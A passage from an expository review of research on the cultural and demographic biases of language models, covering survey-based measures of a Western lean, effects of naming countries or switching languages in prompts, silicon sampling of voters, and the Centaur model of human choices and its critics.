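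This correlation largely reflects the model's closeness to the United States, because any respondent who resembles Americans will resemble culturally distant nations less. The similarity figures also correlated at 0.85 with both income per person and the United Nations' Human Development Index. Both correlations are stronger than the one with distance from the United States, so the model may resemble rich and educated populations in general as much as Western ones.

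Atari and colleagues also gave the model two psychological tests. In the triad task, a participant sees three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and picks the two that go together. Hair and beard belong to the same category, while shampoo and hair are related because people wash their hair with shampoo. People from WEIRD populations tend to pair by category, while people elsewhere more often pair by relationship. The researchers gave the model 20 triads 1,100 times. Among 31 human populations, its choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. But nearly all the human participants took the test on a website, so the comparison is with people who take psychology tests online, not with whole nations.

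The other test concerns self-image. People complete sentences that begin "I am...", and WEIRD participants mostly list personal traits, such as being hard-working, while others more often list social roles and family ties. The researchers asked the model how an average person might complete ten such sentences, and it gave mostly personal traits. Its picture of the average person was therefore also WEIRD.

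The paper also claims that the model is an outlier compared with all the human populations. The model can be an outlier and still lean WEIRD, because even the nearest country can be far from it. The evidence comes from a principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated answers with a few combined scores, ordered by how much of the variation each one captures. On the first two components, which captured 34.3% of the variation, the model again fell closest to WEIRD nations. On the third and fourth, it stood apart from the human populations. Standing out on two of the first 20 components is modest evidence, since some country has to be the most extreme on each one.

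Atari and colleagues posted the paper as a preprint in 2023, and it seems never to have appeared in a journal. Several groups have since run the survey comparison on other models and found the same skew, but they did not repeat the two psychological tests.

### The Inglehart-Welzel map

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler measure, the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, which places each country on two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values and reflects attitudes to religion, family and authority. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance of minorities and support for gender equality and environmental protection.

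The map uses only ten items from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. They cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, national pride, and whether homosexuality and abortion can be justified. The last two items are short indexes, one of post-materialist priorities and one of autonomy. Analysts average each country's answers, put the averages on a common scale and run a principal component analysis. The first two components become the axes after a rescaling, which Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, give as

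x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38 and y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01.

A country with component scores of 1.6 and 0.3 would sit at x = 3.28 and y = 0.47, far towards self-expression and slightly on the secular side. Researchers can place a model on the map as if it were one more country, and measure how far it is from each real one in a straight line:

d = √[(x of model − x of country)² + (y of model − y of country)²].

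Tao and colleagues did this for five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and 107 countries and territories. They told each model to answer as "an average human being" and averaged its position over ten wordings of that instruction. (GPT-3 got only one wording, because OpenAI discontinued it before the researchers could test more.)

All five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries and furthest from African-Islamic ones. GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland and 0.45 from the Netherlands, but 4.10 from Jordan and 4.00 from Libya. GPT-3.5 was closest to Sweden, at 0.24, and 5.14 from Jordan. All five gave strongly self-expressive answers, but they differed on the secular-traditional axis. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were more secular, GPT-4-turbo was more traditional, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 were near the world average.

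Newer models lean the same way. Nguyen and Ahmad placed Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the self-expression side (x = 1.28, y = 0.39), but much nearer the middle than GPT-4o (x = 3.66, y = 0.18). Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, found that Google's Gemma 4 31B falls among the Catholic European countries when it answers as a typical person.

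### Naming a country in the prompt

For each of the 107 countries, Tao and colleagues then told the models to answer as an average person born and living there. The table shows the average distance between a model's answers and those of the country's people, before and after the prompt named the country.

| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Countries where naming helped |
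|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

The share of countries that improved is a poor guide to the size of the improvement. GPT-3 moved closer to 80% of countries, but its average improvement was only 0.28. GPT-4o moved closer to fewer countries, but its average improvement was 0.85. Its average error was still about as large as the distance between its default position and Uruguay.

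The gains were also uneven. Naming Jordan cut GPT-4o's distance from 4.10 to 0.36, but naming Finland raised it from 0.20 to 2.43, and naming Switzerland raised it from 0.45 to 2.48. When a model already answers almost exactly like the Finns, almost any change in its answers increases the distance. That doesn't explain Taiwan, where the distance started at 2.40 and grew to 3.94.

Later papers sometimes describe these results differently. In the original study, the models resembled English-speaking and Protestant European countries when the prompt named no country, and naming one moved them a long way on the map. Not every model fell on the secular side. Czolgowski and Iyasele, however, write that all the models resembled those countries whatever cultural context the prompt specified, and that every model fell in the secular, self-expressive quarter. They correctly report that naming a country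 helped for 71% to 81% of countries with the later GPT models.

The map compares averages, which can hide differences in how answers are distributed. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compared full distributions instead. They gave 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's international polls to a post-trained model from Anthropic, their employer. They measured similarity as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which, unlike the opinion alignment score, ignores the order of the options. By default, the model's answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries.

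When the prompt asked how someone from China or Russia would answer, the model's answers became most similar to those of people in that country. But some of them were caricatures. One question asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31% of both Russians and Americans called it unacceptable. By default, the model chose that answer 0.8% of the time and mostly said that it depends on the situation. Asked to answer as a Russian would, it chose "unacceptable" 73.9% of the time and "acceptable" 0.5% of the time, although 42.1% of Russians chose "acceptable". In its written explanation, it cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity.

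*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that naming a country also partly corrects the Western lean of open models. In that study, software that automatically searches for a better prompt brought the answers of GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, closer to those of many African-Islamic, South Asian and Latin American countries, though some countries were still matched badly. In the 2026 tests by Abels and colleagues, the answers of Gemma 4, another open model, moved towards the named country but consistently fell short of it. They also varied much less than the answers of real people there, so a model could match a country's average without reproducing its disagreements.

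### Asking in another language

Users in Cairo or Beijing are more likely to write in Arabic or Chinese than to tell a model in English where they live, so it matters whether language alone changes the answers. Durmus and colleagues had their model translate the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, and native speakers checked the translations. The model's answers did not shift to match those of people who speak these languages. Its answers in Russian, for example, were still closer to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of Russians.

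Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, got a more positive result with newer models and a different method. They asked eight models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, to estimate the percentage of people who would choose each option on 144 World Values Survey questions. They then compared these estimates with real answers using the opinion alignment score. To test the effect of language, they used the survey's own translations in eight languages for ten countries. Switching to the local language brought the estimates closer to the country's real answers in more than 82% of 240 comparisons. The table shows the eight models' average scores for two countries.

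| What the prompt contained | China, in English | China, in Chinese | Germany, in English | Germany, in German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No country | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.841 | 0.861 |
| An instruction to answer as a member of the country | 0.836 | 0.859 | 0.861 | 0.877 |
| The same, with five examples of real answers from the country | 0.860 | 0.877 | 0.858 | 0.890 |

For these two countries, switching the language by itself helped about as much as naming the country in English, and for China it helped less than naming the country and giving examples. Switching the language is most useful in combination with the other methods, where it adds about 0.02 to 0.03. The table therefore supports a weaker claim than Liu and colleagues' conclusion that changing the language steers models more effectively than existing methods.

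The method may also explain some of the difference from Durmus and colleagues. If someone asks in Chinese what percentage of people would agree with a statement, "people" naturally means people in China. A model could answer on that basis without its own default opinions moving any closer to Chinese ones.

Changing the language of a prompt can also change a model's answers without making them more like those of people who speak that language. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (Vida, Damken and Lauscher, 2024) gave models 6,500 scenarios, in ten languages, in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. The scenarios came from the Moral Machine, a website that had collected about 40 million human decisions of this kind. The models' preferences varied with the language and often differed greatly from people's. Llama 3 even tended to save fewer people rather than more.

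### Models from outside the West

If training data and developers' choices make models Western, models from other places should be less so. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 with Qwen and with BLOOM, an open model trained on text in 46 languages, in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025). For each model, they ranked countries by how closely their people's answers to the World Values Survey matched the model's. They also ranked the countries on each WEIRD trait, using measures such as average years of schooling and income per person. The table shows Kendall's tau between each model's ranking and each trait's ranking, which is 1 when the order is identical and 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

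| Trait of the country | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 | Qwen | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Educated | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Industrialised | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Rich | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Democratic | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

All five models leaned towards WEIRD countries, and BLOOM and Qwen leaned least. Zhou and colleagues attribute BLOOM's weaker lean to its multilingual training. But a model that answers more randomly would also show a weaker link with any trait of a country. The study used a single prompt format, so random answering remains a possible explanation.

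Wealth hardly mattered here, whereas Atari and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 with income. Tau tends to be lower than an ordinary correlation, but for normally distributed data a correlation of 0.85 corresponds to a tau of about 0.65, so the choice of statistic can't explain the gap. The gap more likely arises because Atari and colleagues correlated average answers, while Zhou and colleagues compared spreads of answers and ignored the order of the options. So whether models resemble rich countries depends on how researchers measure resemblance.

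Zhou and colleagues also warn that less WEIRD models were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that conflict with human rights, such as agreeing that a man who can't father children is not a real man. Their figures only weakly support this. BLOOM's answers conflicted with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 15.6% of cases and GPT-4's in 11.9%. But Qwen's rate, 14.0%, was about the same as GPT-3.5's 13.9% and below Llama 3's 14.7%.

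Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, answered more like Americans than like Chinese people when the prompt was in English and named no country. It scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.817 for China, and its lowest scores were for Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788). These differences are several times larger than those between American income groups. Even with a Chinese prompt, an instruction to answer as a Chinese person and five examples of real Chinese answers, DeepSeek-R1 reached only 0.898 for China, about what it scored for the United States with the English prompt.

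High scores can also be misleading, because a respondent who always gave the world's average answer would score well for any country near that average. Liu and colleagues therefore compared DeepSeek-R1 with this imaginary respondent. Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia, which had seemed close to the model, were even closer to the world average. The model matched the United States about as well as the average did, some developed countries better, and most countries worse.

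Czolgowski and Iyasele compared how well Google's Gemma 3 12B, the Polish model Bielik 11B and the Chinese model Qwen3-4B imitated people of different ages, sexes and education levels in three countries. None did best on its own country either, and the worst match of all was Qwen3-4B imitating Chinese people. Qwen3-4B is also by far the smallest of the three, which may explain some of its errors. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) similarly argues that even models built for particular regions lack cultural alignment.

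Nguyen and Ahmad placed 12 models on the Inglehart-Welzel map, asking all the questions in English. The table shows some of their positions. A higher x means more self-expressive values, and a higher y means more secular ones.

| Model | Developer's country | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | United States | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | United States | 6.05 | −1.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | 1.28 | 0.39 |
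| Mistral-7B | France | 3.66 | −1.51 |
| Yi-6B | China | 3.28 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | China | 3.38 | −0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | China | 1.81 | 3.96 |

The researchers could place ten models, and all ten were on the self-expression side, including the four Chinese ones. They couldn't place AceGPT, a model with further training on Arabic text, because it refused to answer the question about national pride under any prompt. When they used the midpoint of the scale in place of the missing answer, as an illustration, AceGPT landed near countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe and not near any Arab country.

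Nguyen and Ahmad conclude that the Western lean may have less to do with training data than with the use of a short English questionnaire. Liu and colleagues showed that the lean does depend partly on the language. But AceGPT and Qwen are a weak test of the training-data explanation, because they don't show how a model would answer if it had learned mostly from non-Western text. AceGPT got its Arabic text late in training, and Qwen's training text is mainly Chinese and English, according to Zhou and colleagues.

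### How stable the measurements are

A more basic objection is that a model may have no stable cultural position to measure. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested three assumptions behind surveys of models on five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The assumptions are that answers stay the same when only the format changes, that likeness to a culture on some topics predicts likeness on others, and that prompts can make a model answer like people from a given culture.

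To test whether the models' answers were stable, they took 180 questions from the collection by Durmus and colleagues. They reversed the answer scale and varied whether the models had to give an option's number or its full text. These format changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

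For the second property, Khan and colleagues used the six cultural dimensions of the psychologist Geert Hofstede, such as individualism versus collectivism. They had the models answer Hofstede's questionnaire as if they were people from 65 countries. They then grouped the countries using all six dimensions, grouped them again using only some, and measured how well the groupings agreed. With one or two dimensions, the agreement was close to chance. The same was true of the human data, so this result is mainly a reason not to judge any culture, human or simulated, on a few topics. That caution also applies to the Inglehart-Welzel map, which has only ten items.

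For the third, they told the models to answer as people from each of the 15 countries. On average, a model's answers were 6.14 times as far from human answers as the answers of different countries were from each other. With automatically optimised prompts, the ratio fell to 1.94. So people from another country were a better guide to a country's opinions than a model imitating it. This is compatible with Tao and colleagues' finding that naming a country usually helped, because a model can improve and still be further off than any human population. The result also supports Atari and colleagues' claim that models are outliers.

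The comparison may exaggerate the distance, though. A model that gives one answer per question will look far from a national average even if it answers like a real person there. In a country where half the people strongly agree and half strongly disagree, the average falls in the middle, and every citizen's answer is half the scale away from it. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the ratio depended heavily on the prompt.

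Khan and colleagues finished with a case study of a paper by Mazeika and colleagues, which had reported that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. That paper had made the model choose between saving people in one country and saving people in another. When Khan and colleagues used a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o again preferred some countries. When they added a "no preference" option, it chose that option in every comparison. They do not conclude that cultural surveys of models are invalid in principle, and they accept that the three properties may hold in particular cases. They advise researchers to register the design of such studies in advance and to look for formats that overturn the result.

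Nguyen and Ahmad's study is a partial answer to this objection, because it separates the sources of instability and then checks what survives. They asked each model the ten questions in three tones (neutral, friendly and combative), with ten wordings of each, and also repeated one prompt ten times. For each model and question, they computed

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeats + spread across prompts) / spread between models.

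If a model's answers on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 0.3 across repeats and 1.2 across prompts, and the average answers of the 12 models have a standard deviation of 1, the ratio is (0.3 + 1.2) / 1 = 1.5. A single run would then not be enough to reliably distinguish this model from a typical one. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question. It was above 1 on six of the ten questions for GPT-4o and on one for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude's figure is a minimum because the researchers could not measure its variation across repeats.

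This ratio's denominator is the spread between models, not between countries, so it shows whether researchers can tell models apart but not whether they can tell a model's answers from Jordan's. The map positions are more informative on that question. A change of tone alone moved Mistral-7B by as much as 2.41 units, more than half the distance Tao and colleagues found between GPT-4o and Jordan. But on average the friendly and combative tones moved the models further towards self-expressive and secular values, not back towards the rest of the world. The Western lean therefore seems real under this kind of questioning, but a claim that a model is closest to Finland rather than the Netherlands is not reliable. Even GPT-4o's position in the new study is 0.45 units from the reference point that Nguyen and Ahmad take from Tao and colleagues, more than twice the distance between GPT-4o and Finland.

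Refusals also limit the method. Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts, so it could not be placed on the map. Countries differ most on questions like these two, and training a model to avoid controversy makes it harder to measure this way.

### Free writing and hiring decisions

Tao and colleagues warn that a model's survey answers may not predict its behaviour in ordinary use. The best sign that the Western lean extends beyond surveys comes from Naous and colleagues (2024). According to Nguyen and Ahmad's summary, the team swapped culturally specific names and items in Arabic text instead of asking about values, and found that models fell back on Western culture even when prompted in Arabic. This included models trained only on Arabic. The result is hard to blame on rating scales or English prompts, the two main weaknesses of the survey studies.

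The hiring test by Khan and colleagues gave a less clear result. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters for technology jobs in two opposite styles, such as individualist and collectivist, producing 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. Five models then rated the letters, either by comparing them directly or by scoring them separately. The researchers also varied whether the models gave reasons, whether the scale had four, five or six points, and whether the models took the role of a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach.

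The models' apparent preferences often changed with the format. The role clearly affected whether they favoured individualist or collectivist letters, and asking for reasons most affected their preferences between letters stressing long-term and short-term goals. Their preferences about hierarchy changed much less. Some variation by role may be reasonable, since an applicant and a manager can want different things from a letter.

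The experiment therefore doesn't show a consistent Western preference in hiring, but it isn't strong evidence against one. GPT-4o wrote both versions of every letter, so a model might prefer one for its quality rather than its cultural style. Khan and colleagues also had no ratings of the letters by people in different countries, so they could not tell which country's hiring decisions the models' choices resembled.

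## Models asked or trained to answer as particular people

A model that answers like Western, educated people by default may still have learned how other people answer. Its training text includes writing by and about many groups, so a prompt that describes a person could get the model to answer like similar people. Santurkar and colleagues got modest improvements by describing a group of Americans, and Tao and colleagues got larger but uneven ones by naming a country. Other researchers have given models much more detailed descriptions of individuals, or trained them further on people's answers.

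### One simulated respondent for each real one

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, argued that a language model has many biases rather than one, and that the description in the prompt determines which of them appears. They introduced the term algorithmic fidelity for how closely the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model match those in real groups. A model could have high fidelity and a skewed default at the same time. If V is a vote and B is a voter's background, then

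P(V) = sum over all backgrounds of P(V given B) × P(B).

Suppose 70% of city voters and 20% of rural voters support a proposal, and a model has learned both figures exactly. If half the population lives in cities, overall support is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 45%. But if city people wrote 80% of the model's training text, its default answer might be 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 60%. The error comes entirely from the mix of backgrounds, so researchers can remove it by supplying backgrounds in the right proportions.

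Argyle and colleagues prompted a model with backgrounds taken from real surveys, a method they named silicon sampling. For each participant in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies, they wrote a short first-person backstory with details such as ethnicity, age, ideology, party and church attendance. They then had the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 complete a sentence about whom the person had voted for, and counted the candidate with more than half of the probability as the simulated vote. The table shows how often it matched the participant's real vote.

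| Group | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| Strong partisans | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Weak partisans | 74% | 74% | 82% |
| Moderates | 77% | 78% | 77% |
| Independents who lean to neither party | 59% | 62% | 53% |

GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it did not include the results of the 2020 election. The model's overall estimates were fairly close to the participants' votes. It estimated Donald Trump's share of the two-party vote at 43.2% in 2016, compared with 47.7% among the participants, and at 47.2% in 2020, compared with 41.2%.

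Much of this accuracy probably comes from the party affiliation given in the backstories. Being a strong Republican nearly determines a person's vote, so GPT-3 only needed to have learned each candidate's party. It did little better than chance on independents in 2020, whose backstories gave no party. Argyle and colleagues point out that political scientists also find these voters hard to predict. But for these voters, a model would have to use what it had learned about the other details in the backstory.

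Two further tests went beyond predicting votes. In one, GPT-3 listed four words describing Democrats or Republicans, as people had done in an earlier survey. The 2,873 people who rated the lists judged 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's to be written by humans. They guessed the writer's politics correctly for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's, where chance is 33%. In the other test, GPT-3 read a participant's answers to eleven survey questions and predicted the twelfth. The strength of association between pairs of answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed from the human data by only 0.026 on average.

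Argyle and colleagues claim only that model answers match those of human groups, not individuals. Even for groups, researchers have many choices to make about prompts and settings, and *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) treats this freedom as a danger in itself. The same paper reports that silicon samples often predicted the correlations in one half of a human sample about as well as the other half did, which is a fair benchmark.

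Results since then have been mixed. In one successful market research study, Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs had models react to product ideas in free text, then converted the text into ratings. According to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), this method reproduced people's ranking of the ideas with about 90% of the reliability that people show when they answer twice. The paper also cites a study of the European Social Survey in which the correlation between simulated and real country averages for the typical question was −0.03 when the prompt named no country and 0.52 when it did.

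*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared a quick and a slow way of building silicon samples with a newer model, GPT-5.4. It found that the quick way was at least as good, but samples from both still differed meaningfully from the human samples. It cites Bisbee and colleagues for the worst cases, in which silicon samples share only shallow similarities with human ones.

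### The right average with too little variety

A simulated sample can mislead by matching a group's average answer but not the spread of its answers. Suppose that 40% of a group answer 1 on a five-point scale, 20% answer 3 and 40% answer 5, for an average of 3. A model that answers 3 every time has the same average, but its answers look like those of a group of moderates, while the real group is divided.

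We can measure the difference by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. For the real group it is 0.4 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.2. The largest possible variance on this scale is 4, when half the people choose each end. Dividing by this maximum gives a normalised variance of 3.2 / 4 = 0.8 for the group and 0 for the model. The opinion alignment score would reflect part of the problem. Making the two distributions match means moving 80% of the answers by two steps, which gives a distance of 1.6 and a score of 1 − 1.6/4 = 0.6.

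Czolgowski and Iyasele described people of different countries, ages, sexes and education levels to Gemma 3 12B and asked how important God is in their lives, on a scale from 1 to 10. Gemma answered 7 for nearly everyone. This is close to the real averages for Slovakia (6.4) and the United States (6.7), but it misses the spread of real answers, since 39% of Americans answer 10. It is also far from the Chinese average of 2.8, so Gemma was not adjusting its average to the person described either.

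Abels and colleagues, who had found Gemma 4's answers too uniform, tried to get more varied answers by giving models better descriptions of the people they answered as. They turned real World Values Survey participants' answers on religion, trust, authority and similar topics into short descriptions of each person's values. A model then answered other survey questions as each person, and the researchers averaged the results. They did this for ten countries with models from five families, including GPT-5.4.

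For most combinations of model and country, these value personas came closer to the countries' real averages than prompts that gave only a country or demographic details. The gains were largest for countries such as Ghana that training data probably covers poorly. Adding nationality helped a lot when the description was demographic but only a little when it already described the person's values. Apparently, a model can infer little about someone's values from age, sex and education unless the prompt also includes where they live.

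The answers also became more varied, but still much less varied than people's. A common remedy is to raise the temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities of a model's possible answers. But flattening moves the average towards the middle of the scale. If a model nearly always answers 4 out of 5, flattening its answers completely gives an average of 3. Abels and colleagues therefore adjusted the probability p of each answer r to

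q ∝ p^(1/T) × e^(βr),

where T is the temperature and β tilts the probabilities back up or down the scale until the average is what it was before. They chose T for each question using only the other questions. The adjusted answers matched the human spread much more closely without changing the averages.

This correction makes a simulated survey more realistic, but it does not show that the model had learned how much people disagree. The spread came from human data, through T, and so did the values in the personas. The model contributed the link between a person's values and their answers to other questions, which it seems to have learned fairly well.

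### Centaur and ten million human choices

A different approach is to train a model directly on what people do. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, collected data from 160 psychology experiments, with 60,092 participants and more than 10 million choices, and rewrote each participant's session as text. Many of the experiments involve learning and decision-making, such as choosing repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts. To make their model, Centaur, they trained Llama 3.1 70B further (fine-tuning) on these sessions, scoring it only on how well it predicted the participants' choices. They kept Llama's own parameters fixed and trained a small set of new ones, 0.15% as many.

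Binz and colleagues kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. The model read a participant's session up to some point and predicted the next choice. They scored it by the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, averaged over all choices, so a lower score is better. They compared Centaur with Llama before the extra training and with psychologists' models of the particular tasks.

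| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines, when the closest training task had two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions based on the Law School Admission Test | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A score of 0.44 means Centaur gave the right choice a typical probability of e^(−0.44), or 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the psychologists' models. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them.

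The last row of the table is the least impressive. Questions on the real admission test have five options, and a model that gave each option equal probability would score 1.61. Unless the experiment offered more options or also recorded other kinds of response, Centaur predicted people's answers to logic questions no better than an even guess would. The researchers deliberately left experiments on logical reasoning out of the training data, so the improvement over Llama must come from something more general, perhaps from learning that people's answers are less predictable than Llama's predictions implied.

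Predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person for a whole session, because the model sees the person's actual earlier choices when it predicts the next one. Binz and colleagues therefore also had Centaur play some tasks from start to finish, reading its own earlier choices instead. In a task with two slot machines, it averaged 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored unfamiliar options to a similar degree. In another task, it reproduced both the average behavior and the spread of strategies across people. So training on individual choices can restore some of the variety that is missing when models answer as personas based on descriptions.

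### What Centaur may have learned instead

Critics agree that Centaur predicts well but dispute why. Many people repeat their earlier choices or alternate between options, so their past choices are a strong clue to the next one. Suppose a participant in a two-option task repeats the previous choice 85% of the time. A model using only this tendency, and no information about the task, would score −(0.85 × ln 0.85 + 0.15 × ln 0.15) ≈ 0.42.

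Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of Centaur's advantage over psychologists' models comes from patterns in participants' past choices. Centaur still beat those models when the researchers removed the task from its input, but it did worse than them on some tasks when the researchers removed the past choices instead.

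Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested the four tasks on which Centaur had predicted people best. They changed each task in three ways, by removing the instructions, by removing everything except the past choices, and by replacing the instructions with an order to always answer J. Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks without instructions or with the order to answer J, and on two of the four with only past choices. A model that followed the order should have answered J every time and predicted people badly. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand the instructions.

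This last test is weaker than it looks, because the text after the false instruction still showed a participant who had pressed other keys. It also still described each trial, including, in one task, the features of each tree and the points the participant would have earned for planting it. To predict that participant well, a model should rely on this record more than on the instruction. Centaur also did reliably better with the original instructions than in any of the altered conditions, on all four tasks. This rules out the strongest version of the shortcut claim, that the instructions, trials and feedback add nothing once the past choices are known. A weaker version could still be true of many tasks. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) notes that both of these studies covered only four experiments each, and extends this kind of test to 32.

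Other critics looked at how Centaur behaves when it makes its own choices. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found that Centaur predicted people's choices well but simulated them poorly in a task where the better option switches partway through. It reports a similar pattern in the two-slot-machine task, where Binz and colleagues had found a close match, so the result may depend on which features of the behaviour researchers compare. On the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Centaur had not trained on, people must work out a sorting rule that changes without warning, and Centaur kept using the old rule far more than people do.

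The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. *Centaur: A model without a theory* objects that nothing in the model imposes the basic limits of human cognition, so it behaves implausibly when an experiment is changed in simple ways. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that matching people's output is not evidence of a human-like mechanism.

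The original paper addresses some of this criticism. Centaur predicted people's moves in economic games with 64% accuracy but an artificial player's moves with only 35%, which suggests that it had learned something specific to people and not just to sequences of choices. Binz and colleagues also describe the unified theory of cognition as a next step, not as something Centaur already provides. But the tests of memory and rule-switching are evidence against the paper's proposal to try out experiments on Centaur in place of human participants.

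The comparison with plain Llama matters more for the question of inheritance than whether Centaur is a good theory of the mind. Before the extra training, Llama predicted people almost as well as the specialised models did (0.58 against 0.56, where lower is better), at least when it could read their earlier choices. Pretraining had therefore taught it something useful about how people behave in experiments, or about how sequences of choices continue. The extra training lowered the score to 0.44, so pretraining had also left a good deal out. Ordinary text contains few records of people's choices one at a time, because people rarely write them down that way. Since the extra training changed so little of the model, it may mostly have taught Llama when to use patterns it already had, but the scores don't measure how much was new.

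Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Centaur's training data still come heavily from WEIRD participants and lack details such as their age and social position. A model trained to choose like the people in psychology experiments will reflect the narrow samples that Henrich and colleagues criticised.

### Training on survey answers to correct a skew

If further training can make a model more like psychology participants, it might also make a model more like a population that the model represents badly. Czolgowski and Iyasele tried this with the Polish model Bielik 11B and the Chinese model Qwen3-4B. They first measured how much each model's answers about the importance of God differed from those of 63 demographic groups in China, Slovakia and the United States. Among American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, 37% answered 10, while Bielik gave 5 in 90% of its answers for that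 group.

For each model, the researchers picked the five groups it matched worst, which were all American for Bielik and all Chinese for Qwen. They then trained each model on about 1,000 to 1,200 examples of those groups' answers to other questions. They left out every question about religion, so the model could not improve by memorising answers to the test question.

Training reduced the distance between Bielik's answers and the real answers for all five target groups, by 14% to 21%. But its answers for other people also changed, as the table shows.

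| People described | Change in Bielik's distance | Change in Qwen's distance |
|---|---|---|
| The five target groups | −16.8% | +13.9% |
| Other Americans | +6.3% | −13.5% |
| Slovaks | −10.4% | +1.6% |
| Other Chinese people | +50.2% | +27.6% |

Bielik seems to have learned to give higher answers for every group. This improved its match with Americans and Slovaks, who on average rate God as fairly important, and worsened its match with the Chinese, who mostly don't. Before training, the five groups it matched worst were all American, and afterwards they were all Chinese and mostly over 65. Across all the groups outside the target, the average change was too small to be statistically reliable, so a researcher who looked only at the average would have missed the worse results for Chinese groups.

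With training, Qwen's answers for four of the five Chinese target groups moved further from their real answers, though with only five groups this could be chance. Czolgowski and Iyasele suggest that Qwen is too small to absorb the correction, or that its earlier post-training counteracted it. Another possibility is that answers about politics and work reveal little about religion in China, since the training examples never showed that these groups are secular.

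The training method also limited variety, because the model learned only the group's most common answer to each question. Even perfect learning would have taught it to give one answer where real people give several. With one test question and three countries, the study can't show how often such training would work. It does show that a correction for one group can spread to others, so researchers need to check each group separately.

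### Imitating a group and resembling it by default

Asking a model to answer as someone from a particular country can bring its answers closer to that country's or move them further away. In Tao and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's answers were close to Jordan's only when the prompt named Jordan, but close to Finland's only when the prompt did not name Finland. Its resemblance to Finns evidently did not come from knowing much about them in particular.

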